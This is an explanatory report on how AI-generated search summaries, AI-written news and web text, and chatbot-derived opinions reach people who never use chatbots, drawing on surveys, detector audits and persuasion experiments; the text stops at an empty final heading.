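# How AI influences people who do not use it, through media and conversation

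## What it means to be exposed to AI without using it

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot write text in reply to whatever a person types. This text also reaches people who didn't ask for it, through search results, newspapers and emails, and chatbot users repeat what they learned to friends, patients and colleagues. AI can therefore influence the opinions, knowledge and language of people who never use a chatbot. Pew Research Center's *Why don’t people use chatbots?* (2026) puts that group at about half of US adults. Research on this influence is new and uses methods from epidemiology, media studies and the statistics of social networks.

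A 68-year-old retired bookkeeper who has never used a chatbot could still be exposed to AI several times in one day. At breakfast she asks Google whether grapefruit interferes with her blood-pressure tablets, and reads only the AI-generated summary above the links. She then opens a newspaper site, where a language model has written three bullet points summarizing a long article on property taxes. A reporter wrote the article, but used AI to transcribe the council meeting and to cut the draft by a third. At eleven she sees her doctor, who checked a question about her drugs with an AI tool that morning and now suggests a change to them. At lunch her daughter-in-law tells her the new school levy is badly designed and gives two reasons. The daughter-in-law decided she was against the levy after asking ChatGPT about it last week, but she doesn't mention that. By evening the bookkeeper is repeating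 one of the reasons on the phone to her sister.

AI's influence reaches people five times in these examples, through the summary, the bullet points, the article, the doctor's advice and the argument about the levy. The sister got the argument third-hand.

The bookkeeper is a *non-user*, a person who never operates an AI chatbot. *Direct exposure* is a person's own use of a chatbot or AI assistant. *Indirect exposure* is contact with AI-generated or AI-shaped content or views without operating a chatbot. Users are indirectly exposed too, as the daughter-in-law is when she reads the same newspaper. Indirect exposure counts whether or not the person notices it. The bookkeeper could have known that AI wrote the search summary, because Google labels it, but she had no way to tell that ChatGPT was behind the remark about the levy.

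### Ambient and personal exposure

*The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, April 2026) uses a similar pair of terms and proposes studying AI the way epidemiologists study the environment. Air-pollution researchers distinguish ambient exposure, the concentration of a pollutant in the air a whole city shares, from personal exposure, the amount one resident takes in. Traffic, industry and regulation determine the ambient level. Two people in the same city still get different doses because they spend their days in different places and their bodies differ.

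Applied to AI, ambient exposure means exposure to the algorithms in shared information and institutions, such as software that ranks search results, curates news feeds, sorts emergency patients or scores credit applications. Personal exposure means deliberate use, such as asking a chatbot for health advice or writing with a model. One of the paper's drawings shows a patient who reads a newspaper and uses no AI, but is still exposed to it through a doctor who relies on diagnostic algorithms and through a relative's AI-mediated care.

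People who choose not to use AI can still be exposed to it. *Generative AI and News Report 2025* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2025) found that 64% of people in the UK had seen an AI-generated search answer in the past week, compared with 29% in France. This was probably because Google had not yet launched its AI summaries in France, so the company's product decision determined how many people there saw them, regardless of what they thought about AI.

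Parikh and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with air pollution also has several limits. Air pollution does harm, while AI can help or harm, and moderate use might help where extreme use hurts. Pollution has a location, but a single model update can change what millions of people read, wherever they live. Exposure to AI also spreads through social networks, more like an infection than like smog. The two categories also overlap, since a person who scrolls through health posts picked by an algorithm is subject to the algorithm and is also choosing to scroll.

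The AI terms also differ from those in air-pollution research in a way that matters more for the study of influence. In air-pollution research, personal exposure includes the ambient pollutant that a person breathes in, measured at the person instead of at the monitoring station. In the AI version, personal exposure covers only deliberate use, which leaves no word for the dose of ambient AI that a particular non-user receives, such as how many summaries she read or how many of her friends consult ChatGPT. Indirect exposure, as defined above, covers that dose. It is also narrower than ambient exposure in one respect, because it excludes AI that affects a person without putting text or an opinion in front of her, such as an insurer's algorithm that rejects the bookkeeper's claim.

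### What reaches a non-user

Text that a model wrote is the easiest kind to study because all of its wording comes from the model. An AI detector (a classifier that estimates from a text's wording whether AI wrote or substantially edited it) can analyze it, and a publisher can label it. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) describes a nine-country survey in which 57% of respondents had seen or engaged with an AI-generated search answer in the past week and 20% had seen a bullet-point AI news summary. Only 24% had seen a label saying that AI had helped make a piece of content.

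AI's influence is harder to judge in text that a person wrote with a model's help. In the UK, 56% of journalists use AI at least weekly, according to *AI at work* (Gupta, 2026), and many of the tools do routine tasks such as transcribing interviews or turning finished stories into social media posts. An article based on a machine transcript probably reads just as it would have anyway. But if a model shortened an article about a proposed levy by a third, it might have cut the only paragraph in favour of the levy. AI's influence on such a text is the difference between the published version and the one the writer would have produced alone, but nobody has that second version to compare.

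People can also be exposed to AI through the views of someone who consulted a model, even though the wording may show no trace of it. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Pew's February 2026 survey, 42% of US adults used chatbots to search for information and 20% to get medical advice, while 38% of employed adults used them for tasks at work. These users can pass on what they learned to colleagues and family, but they filter it first. The daughter-in-law may have dropped the arguments she found weak and added one of her own, and the result gained credibility because it came from a relative. This could weaken or strengthen the model's influence. The definition doesn't settle which, and only experiments can.

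In a December 2025 poll reported in Mediaite's *Overhyped?*, 5% of US adults said they look first to family, friends or acquaintances for information about a breaking news event, while 1% named AI chatbots. This gives some sense of why conversation deserves attention. Another 28% named search engines, but people who search don't always see AI summaries. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) notes that Google turns its summaries off for some news queries, particularly on breaking stories.

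### Hard cases

The definitions count reading an AI search summary as indirect exposure, even though a model answered the bookkeeper's question roughly as a chatbot would. The exposure is indirect because she asked for search results and the search company chose to put a model's answer on top. Simon draws a similar distinction and calls such encounters "incidental". The distinction is less clear when a search engine lets people reply to the summary, because someone who types a follow-up question to the model has started to operate a chatbot.

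When a doctor uses AI, the patient's kind of exposure depends on what the AI did. Advice that the doctor gives after consulting a model is a view, and the patient's exposure is indirect. A letter that a model drafted and the doctor corrected is assisted text. If hospital software only moved the patient up the queue, she had what Parikh and colleagues call ambient exposure, but AI shaped nothing she read or heard. Two-thirds of US physicians reported using AI in their practice in 2024, according to figures that Parikh and colleagues cite.

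A harder case is a bookkeeper whose grandson types her question into ChatGPT and reads the answer aloud. She hears the model's own words and still counts as a non-user, although her exposure is essentially the same as his. The definitions sort people by who operates the machine, which is easy to ask about in a survey but only loosely related to how much AI output reaches them.

Surveys can also count people as non-users even though they have used AI directly. Thirty-five percent of US adults own a smart speaker such as an Amazon Echo. Talking to its AI assistant is direct exposure, but an owner may truthfully tell a pollster that she doesn't use chatbots. Before 2026, Pew asked whether people had *ever used* a chatbot, and in 2026 it asked whether they *ever use* one. Someone who tried ChatGPT for a week in 2023 and then stopped would have answered yes to the old question but can answer no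 to the new one.

### How many non-users read AI summaries

With that caution, the February 2026 survey is the best available guide to the size of the group. Of 5,119 US adults, 49% said they use chatbots and 51% said they do not. Use was much more common among those aged 18 to 29 (66%) than among those 65 and over (23%). The results probably also depend on how the question is worded. In a smaller 2025 survey that Parikh and colleagues analyse, 57% of adults used generative AI for at least one personal purpose.

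Two-thirds of non-users told Pew Research Center that they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next 12 months. Lack of interest was a major reason for 60% of them, worry about personal information for 54% and distrust of the answers for 45%.

In the same survey, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, 30% said they do not, and 10% were not sure. Gottfried and colleagues break summary reading down by age and gender but not by chatbot use, so we can only calculate limits on how many people read the summaries but never use a chatbot.

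At least 11% of adults must be non-users who read summaries, because 60% of adults read summaries and 51% are non-users, which adds up to 111%. The share can be at most 51%, which would require every non-user to read summaries.

Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries* gives the share of each age group that reads the summaries. Repeating the same calculation within each group narrows this range.

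| Age | Never use chatbots | Read AI summaries | Both, at least | Both, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 34% | 72% | 6% | 34% |
| 30–49 | 39% | 68% | 7% | 39% |
| 50–64 | 58% | 59% | 17% | 58% |
| 65 and over | 77% | 38% | 15% | 38% |
| All adults | 51% | 60% | 11% | 51% |

Many people aged 65 and over are non-users, but only 38% read summaries, so at most 38% of this age group can be both non-users and readers. Weighting the four groups by their rough shares of the adult population lowers the maximum overlap for all adults from 51% to about 42%. The minimum stays at 11%.

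The true figure within that range is a matter of judgment. If chatbot users and non-users in each age group were equally likely to read AI summaries, about 29% of adults would read them without using chatbots. The real number is probably lower, because people who avoid chatbots out of distrust have the same reason to skip summaries. But the 10% who weren't sure may include many who read summaries without recognising them. If all of them do, the minimum rises from 11% to 21%. Sampling error could shift these limits by a couple of points. Even at 11%, more than a fifth of non-users read text that a model wrote, not counting any that reaches them through newspapers, doctors or relatives.

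### What a comparison of users and non-users misses

A researcher who wants to know whether AI has turned people against a school levy would naturally compare opposition among chatbot users and non-users, and treat the difference as the effect of AI.

Suppose that AI-written summaries and AI-assisted articles have raised opposition by three percentage points among everyone in town, and that using a chatbot adds another two. Opposition has then risen by five points among users and three among non-users. When the researcher compares the two groups, the gap is two points. That is a correct estimate of what chatbot use adds in a town already full of material influenced by AI, but it leaves out the three-point rise that both groups share.

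Conversation further distorts the comparison between users and non-users. If users persuade relatives who don't use AI, opposition among non-users rises towards the users' level and the gap shrinks, so the influence looks smaller as it spreads. Statisticians call it interference when one person's treatment affects another person's outcome. Users and non-users also differ in age and many other ways, which adds to the distortion, but removing those differences wouldn't solve this problem. Even if chatbots were assigned at random within a town, everyone would still read the same newspaper. A gap of zero would be equally consistent with AI changing nobody's mind and with AI moving everybody's opinion by the same amount.

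## AI-written text on the web and in the news

AI text can get into a local newspaper through its reporters or their sources. A reporter may ask a model for a first draft, or may write the story and have a model tighten it. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, describe an article in the Calexico Chronicle that a person had apparently written, but that contained an AI-generated quotation about planting greenery at schools. The source had probably sent in the quotation ready-made, and the reporter may not have known that it was AI-generated. Editors usually publish such texts without mentioning AI, and readers take in the facts, some of the wording, and the framing (what the text emphasises and leaves out).

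AI-written text can change non-users' opinions only if they read it and it affects them differently from what a person would have written in its place. Researchers know a good deal about how much AI text outlets publish, but much less about whether people read it and how it affects them.

### How much of the web AI writes

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) measured AI text on the web for Pew Research Center. They used 49 snapshots of the public web, taken between January 2021 and July 2026 by Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that takes one roughly every month. They drew 10,000 English-language pages at random from each snapshot, 490,000 in all, and ran the text through an AI detector, Open Pangram, which scores each page from 0 (entirely human) to 1 (entirely AI). They counted every page that scored 0.2 or more, so the count includes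 pages that a person wrote and AI substantially edited.

The detector flagged 10% of the July 2026 sample, but many pages in that sample are older than ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Among pages with a publication date after the release, it flagged 35%.

The 35% figure is based on far fewer pages. Only 10% to 15% of webpages carry a publication date in their code, which leaves at most about 1,500 of the 10,000 pages from July. Sites that date their pages may also use AI more or less than other sites do, and Pew Research Center cautions that the figure describes dated pages, not the web as a whole. The figure has some outside support, since Dolezal and colleagues used a different archive and method and also arrived at 35% for newly published websites.

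AI text is much more common on some kinds of site than on others:

| Domain | Flagged, early 2021 | Flagged, early 2026 | Pages checked, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| .com | 1.09% | 9.35% | 41,116 |
| .org | 0.83% | 4.59% | 6,363 |
| .edu | 0.57% | 1.03% | 1,571 |
| .gov | 0.41% | 0.76% | 669 |

### False alarms and misses

The detector flagged about 320 of 29,366 .com pages from early 2021, or 1.09%. ChatGPT didn't exist yet, and earlier models produced very little of the web, so people must have written nearly all of those 320 pages. The 1.09% therefore estimates the detector's false-positive rate, the share of human texts it wrongly flags. Pew Research Center checked this by running 62,370 pages through a commercial detector, Pangram 3.3, which flagged hardly any of the pages from before ChatGPT.

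If Open Pangram still flags human writing as AI equally often, about one percentage point of the 9.35% for .com pages in 2026 is false alarms and the rest is AI-written text. The government figure is much less reliable because the detector flagged about two .gov pages in early 2021 and about five in early 2026, which is too few to show that AI text on government sites has increased.

Detectors also miss AI text, which pushes the count the other way. A detector's *sensitivity* is the share of AI texts that it catches. If *p* is the true share of AI pages, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-positive rate, then

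flagged share = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

and so

*p* = (flagged share − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

When a detector with a 1% false-positive rate flags 10% of texts, the true share of AI text is 9.1% if the detector catches all AI text and 12.7% if it catches 72% of it.

The best detectors now almost never flag human writing as AI-generated. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, found that the detector Pangram 4.1 flagged none of 9,687 human texts and caught 97% of texts written entirely by AI. Human text that a model has rewritten is harder to detect. In a test on scientific abstracts described in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts but missed 26.5% of AI-rewritten abstracts in the social sciences and 45.2% in the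 health sciences. Since many writers use AI to edit rather than draft, counts of flagged text probably understate how much text AI has written or edited.

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) tried to correct for both false alarms and misses. They analysed 5.1 million Common Crawl pages in all languages, estimating false alarms from pages dated before 2022 and misses from known AI texts. They estimated that about 24% of pages had AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. For English-only pages, the figure was 32.8%, more than three times what Pew found a month earlier.

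Part of the gap comes from what each team counted. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text. They also ran Open Pangram at a setting that flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, compared with about 1% at Pew's setting, so it probably caught more lightly edited text and raised more false alarms. The rest of the gap depends on the correction for AI text that the detector missed. This correction is the least certain step because nobody has a large set of real webpages for which it is known whether AI was used. AI had probably written or edited between a tenth and a third of English-language pages by mid-2026, depending mostly on how much AI editing a page needs to be counted. The two teams agree that the share is rising and is much higher on .com sites than on university and government sites.

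### Newspapers

Russell and colleagues collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025, and ran them through an earlier version of Pangram. It flagged 9.1% of the articles, classifying 5.2% as AI-generated and about 4% as a mix of human and AI passages.

False positives are too rare to account for this. The team ran Pangram on 5,029 opinion articles from before December 2022, and it flagged 5 of them, or 0.1%. Some of the paper's authors work at Pangram Labs, so a check with a competing detector, GPTZero, is also useful. On a test set of 1,000 articles, GPTZero agreed with 98.4% of Pangram's human labels and 78.4% of its AI labels. If those rates hold for the whole collection, GPTZero would have flagged about 8.6% of the articles, close to Pangram's figure.

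AI text was more common in small papers. Pangram flagged 9.3% of articles in papers with a circulation below 100,000, and 1.7% in larger ones. Rates also varied by owner and subject, and were highest for weather stories. Pangram flagged 81% of weather stories at Advance Publications, which says it uses AI to write them. It flagged 11.7% of health stories and 5.2% of crime stories. It also flagged 31% of articles in languages other than English, mostly Spanish. A non-user who reads a small Spanish-language paper may therefore see far more AI text in the news than a heavy ChatGPT user who reads the New York Times.

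At the big national papers, AI text is mostly in the opinion section. In summer 2025, the AI detector Pangram flagged 4.56% of opinion pieces in the New York Times, Washington Post and Wall Street Journal, compared with 0.71% of their news articles. Most of the flagged opinion pieces came from guest writers such as politicians, executives and scientists, while regular columnists hardly use AI. Most flagged pieces mixed human and AI text, so a senator, for example, may have written the argument and had a model polish it. The detector cannot distinguish that from a piece in which the model supplied the argument.

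Readers are seldom told that AI helped write an article. Russell and colleagues read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and only seven disclosed the use of AI. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI. The team also checked the facts in 100 articles that Pangram labelled AI-generated and 100 that it labelled human, and found at least one made-up claim, such as an invented quotation or a wrong statistic, in 41 of the AI articles and 5 of the human ones. Through such errors, AI can directly affect what non-users believe, even if the article has no slant.

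Nobody has repeated the audit on the same scale, but the share may have grown. Desai and colleagues used 1,000 news articles from November 2026, and Pangram 4.1 labelled 812 of them as human, which leaves nearly 19% with some sign of AI. They collected the articles to test detectors, not to represent the American press, so this percentage isn't comparable with the audit's.

### Political campaigns

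AI text from political campaigns has a political purpose, which AI text in newspapers usually lacks. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) examined the websites, emails and X posts of 12,977 candidates for US office between 2023 and 2025. The detector Pangram flagged 7.6% of nearly 30,000 text samples as AI-generated. The rate was 8.2% for X posts, 7.5% for campaign websites and 3.7% for emails, though the X figure is less reliable because detectors do worse on short texts. A separate model classified 6.1% of about 105,000 images as AI-generated.

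AI content in races for state legislatures and the US House rose between 2024 and 2025. Incumbents used about a fifth less than challengers. The researchers found only one campaign website that mentioned AI-made content, and no disclosure in any of 505 X posts with flagged images. About half of US states have laws on AI in elections, but most apply only to "materially deceptive" material, so a candidate generally doesn't have to disclose that a chatbot wrote their policy page.

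### Whether reading AI text changes opinions

*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI-written account of an event leaves readers with different opinions than a human-written one does. The 1,912 participants, chosen to resemble the US population, each read short summaries of the Seattle General Strike of 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work, and of a series of student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments.

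The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of four versions. One came from Wikipedia. OpenAI's GPT-4o, since surpassed by newer models, wrote the other three: one after a neutral request, one with a liberal slant and one with a conservative slant. All three AI versions were factually accurate. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

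| Version | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – | – |
| AI, neutral request | 3.57 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| AI, liberal slant | 3.67 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| AI, conservative slant | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. A *d* of 0.14 is small. If you picked one person at random from the neutral AI group and one from the Wikipedia group, the AI reader would be the more liberal one about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

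The comparison with Wikipedia makes this experiment especially useful for studying indirect exposure, because a non-user who reads an AI-written article would otherwise usually have read a human-written one.

However, there are good reasons not to rely heavily on the 0.14. When Shu and colleagues analysed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the neutral AI summaries had no clear effect in any group, and a further analysis found moderate evidence of no effect. The researchers also chose events that few people know. Karell told Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, that famous events such as the September 11 attacks would probably have given null results, because people already have firm opinions about them. Participants also answered straight after reading, so the experiment didn't test whether the shift lasted a week.

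The slanted versions are closer to political messages, since someone told the model which side to favour. The liberal slant produced the experiment's firmest result, moving liberals, moderates and conservatives by about a fifth of a point each. The conservative slant had a clear effect only on people who were already conservative. Shu and colleagues say these effects are about as large as those in earlier work on AI persuasion. Labels may not help much. Russell and colleagues cite research in which telling readers that AI wrote a message often failed to make it less persuasive.

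A campaign can use AI text to persuade people slightly on subjects where they have no settled view. It is still uncertain whether an ordinary newspaper shifts its readers' opinions when it uses AI without trying to persuade them.

### Scarce attention

People in experiments read text because researchers ask them to, but most political text outside experiments goes unread. For this reason, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues argue in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) that fears about AI's effect on public opinion are probably exaggerated. They expect most people to keep reading relatively little political news, however much of it AI produces, and lasting changes in opinion across a whole population to remain difficult to achieve.

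In *The Unequal Challenge of Learning from Under-Informative News*, Trexler (2026) describes political news consumption as highly uneven, with few people going directly to news outlets and many coming across news by chance on social media and aggregators.

This is a strong argument against the idea that AI will sway the public by flooding the web. It is much weaker where AI text replaces human text that people were already reading. Suppose the bookkeeper spends twenty minutes a day with her local paper. If the paper's staff start using AI to write, she will spend some of those twenty minutes reading AI text, even though she has no more attention to spare than before. Any influence on her then depends on how the AI text differs from the human text it replaces. The best evidence on that question is Shu's experiment, which found a small and uncertain effect.

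*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* also describes an exception: AI helps most where a shortage of staff or money used to limit what someone could publish. This fits the audits well, since small newspapers use more AI than large ones, and political challengers use more than incumbents. But money can't be the whole explanation in politics, because better-funded campaigns also used slightly more AI.

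### Published text and read text

Because readers' attention is so uneven, the share of published articles that contain AI text can be very different from the share among the articles people read. In a hypothetical area, one large newspaper and ten small ones each publish 100 articles a day. AI text appears in 1.7% of the large paper's articles and 9.3% of the small papers', or about 8.6% of all articles published. If people there do 80% of their reading in the large paper and the rest in the small ones, only about 3.2% of the articles they read contain AI text, compared with 9.3% for a household that reads only a small paper.

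Visokay and colleagues found the same pattern across the web. They sorted sites into six tiers using PageRank, which scores a site by how many important sites link to it. In the most central tier, which includes Wikimedia, Harvard and the Financial Times, 11.6% of pages contained AI text in August 2026. In the least central tier, which is full of small businesses and personal sites, 27.5% of pages did. About four-fifths of the growth since 2021 came from the two least central tiers, where a typical page probably has few readers.

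PageRank can also be read as the share of time that an imaginary surfer who follows links at random would spend on each site. Averaged over the study period, this surfer spends 30% of the time in the top tier, which holds only 4% of pages. Combining these shares with the August 2026 rates suggests that roughly 15% to 21% of the surfer's time would go to pages with AI text, which make up 24% of all pages.

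People don't follow links at random, though, and much of what they read isn't in Common Crawl. The archive leaves out text behind logins and inside apps, including most of the big social media platforms. A good estimate of exposure would have to weight each source by the time people spend reading it.

### Why readers can't report their own exposure

Asking people how often they read AI-written text would be simpler, but their answers may be unreliable. Earlier studies that Russell and colleagues cite found that readers rarely recognise such text without cues or experience. Publishers seldom provide these cues, so someone who answers "never" may mean only that she has never noticed a label.

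Social media makes this worse. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that a chatbot user knows where the advice came from, while a person who scrolls past an AI-generated health claim may never learn that AI wrote it. On X, anyone can read the AI system Grok's public replies to other people's questions. Researchers can't easily use platform records to trace who sees AI-written text, because the platforms have withdrawn much of the access that researchers once used to study how posts spread.

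A survey that asks people whether they have seen AI-written text can miss a real effect if their answers are unreliable. Suppose 500 people in a town have read AI-written articles about the school levy and 500 have not, and that 53% of the readers oppose the levy compared with 50% of the others, a difference of three points. If nobody can recognise AI text, readers and non-readers are equally likely to say they have seen some. The people who say yes and the people who say no then include the same mix of readers and non-readers, so opposition is 51.5% in both groups and the survey shows no effect. Even if 40% of the readers and only 20% of the others say yes, the survey shows a difference of just 0.7 points.

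The answers can also suggest an effect that doesn't exist. People who distrust AI may be quicker to suspect that it wrote what they read. If they are also more likely to oppose the levy for unrelated reasons, opposition will be more common among people who report seeing AI text, even if the articles changed nobody's mind. A larger survey would fix neither error. A researcher would need to know what each person read and check those texts with a detector, which would still miss some AI-edited articles.

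## AI summaries in search results

AI search summaries are easier to study than AI text in newspapers because search engines label the summaries, and researchers can remove them to see what people do without them. Experiments have compared pages with and without AI answers using mock search results, a newspaper's website and Google itself.

### How a summary reaches people who avoid AI

When the bookkeeper asks Google whether grapefruit interferes with her tablets, Google's software first determines whether to show a summary. If so, it retrieves relevant web pages, and a version of Google's Gemini model uses them to write a summary with links to the sources. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. The summary usually appears above the other results, whether or not she wants it.

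The wording of a search strongly affects whether an AI summary appears. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending queries through Google from the United States in March and April 2026. Summaries appeared for 64.7% of queries phrased as questions and 9.5% of other queries. They were more common for health (26.6%) than for politics (7.5%). The researchers suspect that people who type full questions tend to know less about the topic and rely more on the answer.

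Estimates of how often summaries appear depend on the mix of queries. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery got a summary for 13.7% of their queries, but more than half of the queries were about sports and only 8% were questions. In *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026), two-thirds of the queries were questions, and 67% of its US queries in 2025 produced a summary. The best estimate is probably from *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), which recorded people's own searches in January and February 2026. Google produced a summary for about 42% of them.

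Google can also raise this share without anyone changing their habits. Aral and colleagues ran the same queries in 2024 and 2025, and the number of countries with summaries rose from 7 to 229. The share of Covid queries with a summary rose from 1% to 66%, though there were only 74 such queries.

### Whether summaries change opinions

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment, with the main hypotheses published in advance. Each of 2,004 US adults looked at a mock search results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. The page listed twelve results in random order: four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral.

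About a fifth of the participants saw only this list. The others also saw a 100-word summary of it by GPT-4o, at the top or in the middle of the page. The researchers had told the model to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms. Participants then rated, on six-point scales, how good or bad the product or practice was, how likely they were to use it, and whether they supported restricting it.

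| Outcome | Shift towards a benefits summary | Cohen's *d* | Shift towards a harms summary | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Intention | 0.15 (not significant) | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Policy view | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.23 |

These effects are small. The shifts in attitude are about as large as the one liberal-slanted history summaries produced in the experiment by Shu and colleagues.

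The summaries contained nothing that wasn't already in the results, and participants spent about as long on the page with or without a summary. The shift must therefore come from which information the model selected and how it was worded. Placement mattered less. A summary of harms moved attitudes 0.26 points further at the top of the page than in the middle, but position made no clear difference to intentions or policy views.

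The experiment shows the effect a one-sided summary can have. Google's summaries may not have the same effect, since nobody tells Google's model to leave out the harms of raw milk. Participants also didn't choose the topic and couldn't click on the links.

Summaries of benefits most affected people who knew little about the issue and people who trusted AI. They clearly changed attitudes only among participants who scored above about 3.4 on a six-point scale of trust in AI. This matters for non-users because many of them avoid chatbots out of distrust for the answers. Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* found that 46% of adults who had seen search summaries had little or no trust in them.

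Distrust seems to be only a partial defence, though. The researchers found no sign that a summary of harms changed attitudes less among people who distrusted AI, although it clearly changed intentions and policy views only among more trusting people. The bookkeeper might dismiss a summary that calls grapefruit harmless but still think worse of grapefruit after reading one that warns her about it. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main result because participants rated their trust and familiarity after seeing the page, and the page may have affected their ratings.

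### What people read after a summary

A slanted or mistaken summary probably has more influence on someone who reads nothing else. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. People clicked on a result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session on 26% of the pages with a summary and 16% of the others. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in about 1% of visits to pages that had one.

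These figures don't show that summaries caused the difference, because searches that produce summaries tend to have different purposes from those that don't. Someone who types "how many ounces are in a pound" wants one fact and may leave without clicking, whether or not there is a summary. Someone who types "county library" wants the library's website and will click through to it. The first search is much more likely to produce a summary. According to Fortune (2025), Pew's data showed summaries for 8% of searches of one or two words and 53% of searches of ten words or more.

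After Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the length and form of the query and for differences between people, the odds of clicking on a result were still about half as high when the page had a summary. But two queries of the same length and form can have different purposes. The team also collected the results pages on 10 and 11 April, after the searches, so some people may have seen a different page from the one in the data. The researchers say they can't make causal claims.

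Agarwal and Sen dealt with this problem by randomly hiding summaries. Their participants installed a browser extension that recorded their searches for two weeks. For 374 of them, it also removed any Google summary and moved the other results up to fill the gap, while 396 saw Google as usual. Over 95% in both groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

| Searches | Clicks per search, summaries shown | Clicks per search, summaries hidden |
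|---|---|---|
| Google produced a summary | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Google produced no summary | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Summaries reduced clicks to outside websites by 38% when they appeared, and a June 2026 revision reported by PPC Land puts the fall at 39.8%. Of these searches, 72% ended without a click to an outside website with summaries, compared with 54% without them. The small difference in the bottom row is within the range of chance, as expected, because the extension changed nothing on those pages. Summaries therefore cause people to read fewer of the pages they summarize. The two groups were equally satisfied with Google.

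The study compared people by age and by comfort with AI tools, but not by whether they used chatbots. Hiding summaries added 0.32 clicks per search among people over 37 and 0.18 among younger people. It added 0.28 among people comfortable with AI and 0.15 among the rest. Non-users tend to be older, which would make the effect larger, but they are probably also less comfortable with AI, which would make it smaller. Even so, people less comfortable with AI clearly clicked less when a summary appeared. This is the closest the research comes to showing that summaries change the behavior of people who avoid AI.

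### Whether readers' attention becomes more alike

If thousands of people get their news from similar AI answers, they might all read about the same things. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment that the Washington Post ran on its website in October and November 2024. Of 37,561 readers who used the site's search engine, 26,639 saw only ordinary results, while 10,922 saw the results below an AI answer that cited up to five Post articles.

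The researchers sorted the articles into 58 topics and called the 14 that reached the most readers "shared". Readers with AI answers consumed 69% more material on shared topics. The average similarity between two readers' mixes of topics rose from 0.026 to 0.068, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same mix). But the ten most popular topics made up a smaller share of the average reader's consumption, 36.7% instead of 40.7%.

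The first of these findings depends heavily on how Lee and colleagues counted. They gave an AI answer on the screen the same weight as an opened article, whether or not anyone read it, and these answers account for 98% of the increase in shared material. When they counted only opened articles, shared topics reached slightly fewer of the readers with AI answers (35.1%) than of those without (36.9%).

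The similarity score has a related weakness. A pair of readers scored zero if either had opened no article with a known topic. An AI answer counts as consumption as soon as it appears, so part of the rise in similarity comes from having fewer zeros. People probably did read many of the answers, since they spent 74 seconds per search instead of 60. But the experiment measured topics, not opinions, and two readers who see the same answer about a school levy can still disagree about it.

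The Washington Post results may not carry over to Google. Readers who got AI answers searched 29% more often, so they opened slightly more articles overall even though they opened fewer per search. On Google, summaries didn't lead people to search more, so they visited fewer websites in total.

### Which sources the summaries use

Google's choice of sources affects which version of a subject people read. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found that about 30% of the domains cited in a typical summary didn't appear on the first page of results. People who used to read the top few links may now get information from sites they wouldn't otherwise have seen.

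Researchers disagree about whether AI summaries cite more credible sources than ordinary search results do. Aral and colleagues found that summaries cited more low-credibility sources, more right-leaning and centrist sources, and fewer little-visited websites, but they could rate only about a fifth of the domains. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found that summaries cited more credible sources. On a credibility scale from 0 to 1, the sources in summaries averaged 0.73 and those on the first page of results averaged 0.61, partly because half of the ordinary links led to social media and similar sites.

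But most people don't read the whole first page. When Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery compared summaries with only the first three links, the links scored slightly higher, at 0.75 against 0.74, so the average quality of sources has hardly changed for a person who would otherwise have clicked near the top. The two teams also used different queries in different years, which may explain some of the disagreement.

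Aral and colleagues also found that the sentences within a summary resembled one another more than the snippets in a list of results did, even after they used software to rewrite both in a similar style. Someone who reads only the summary probably gets a narrower range of information.

### How often summaries are wrong

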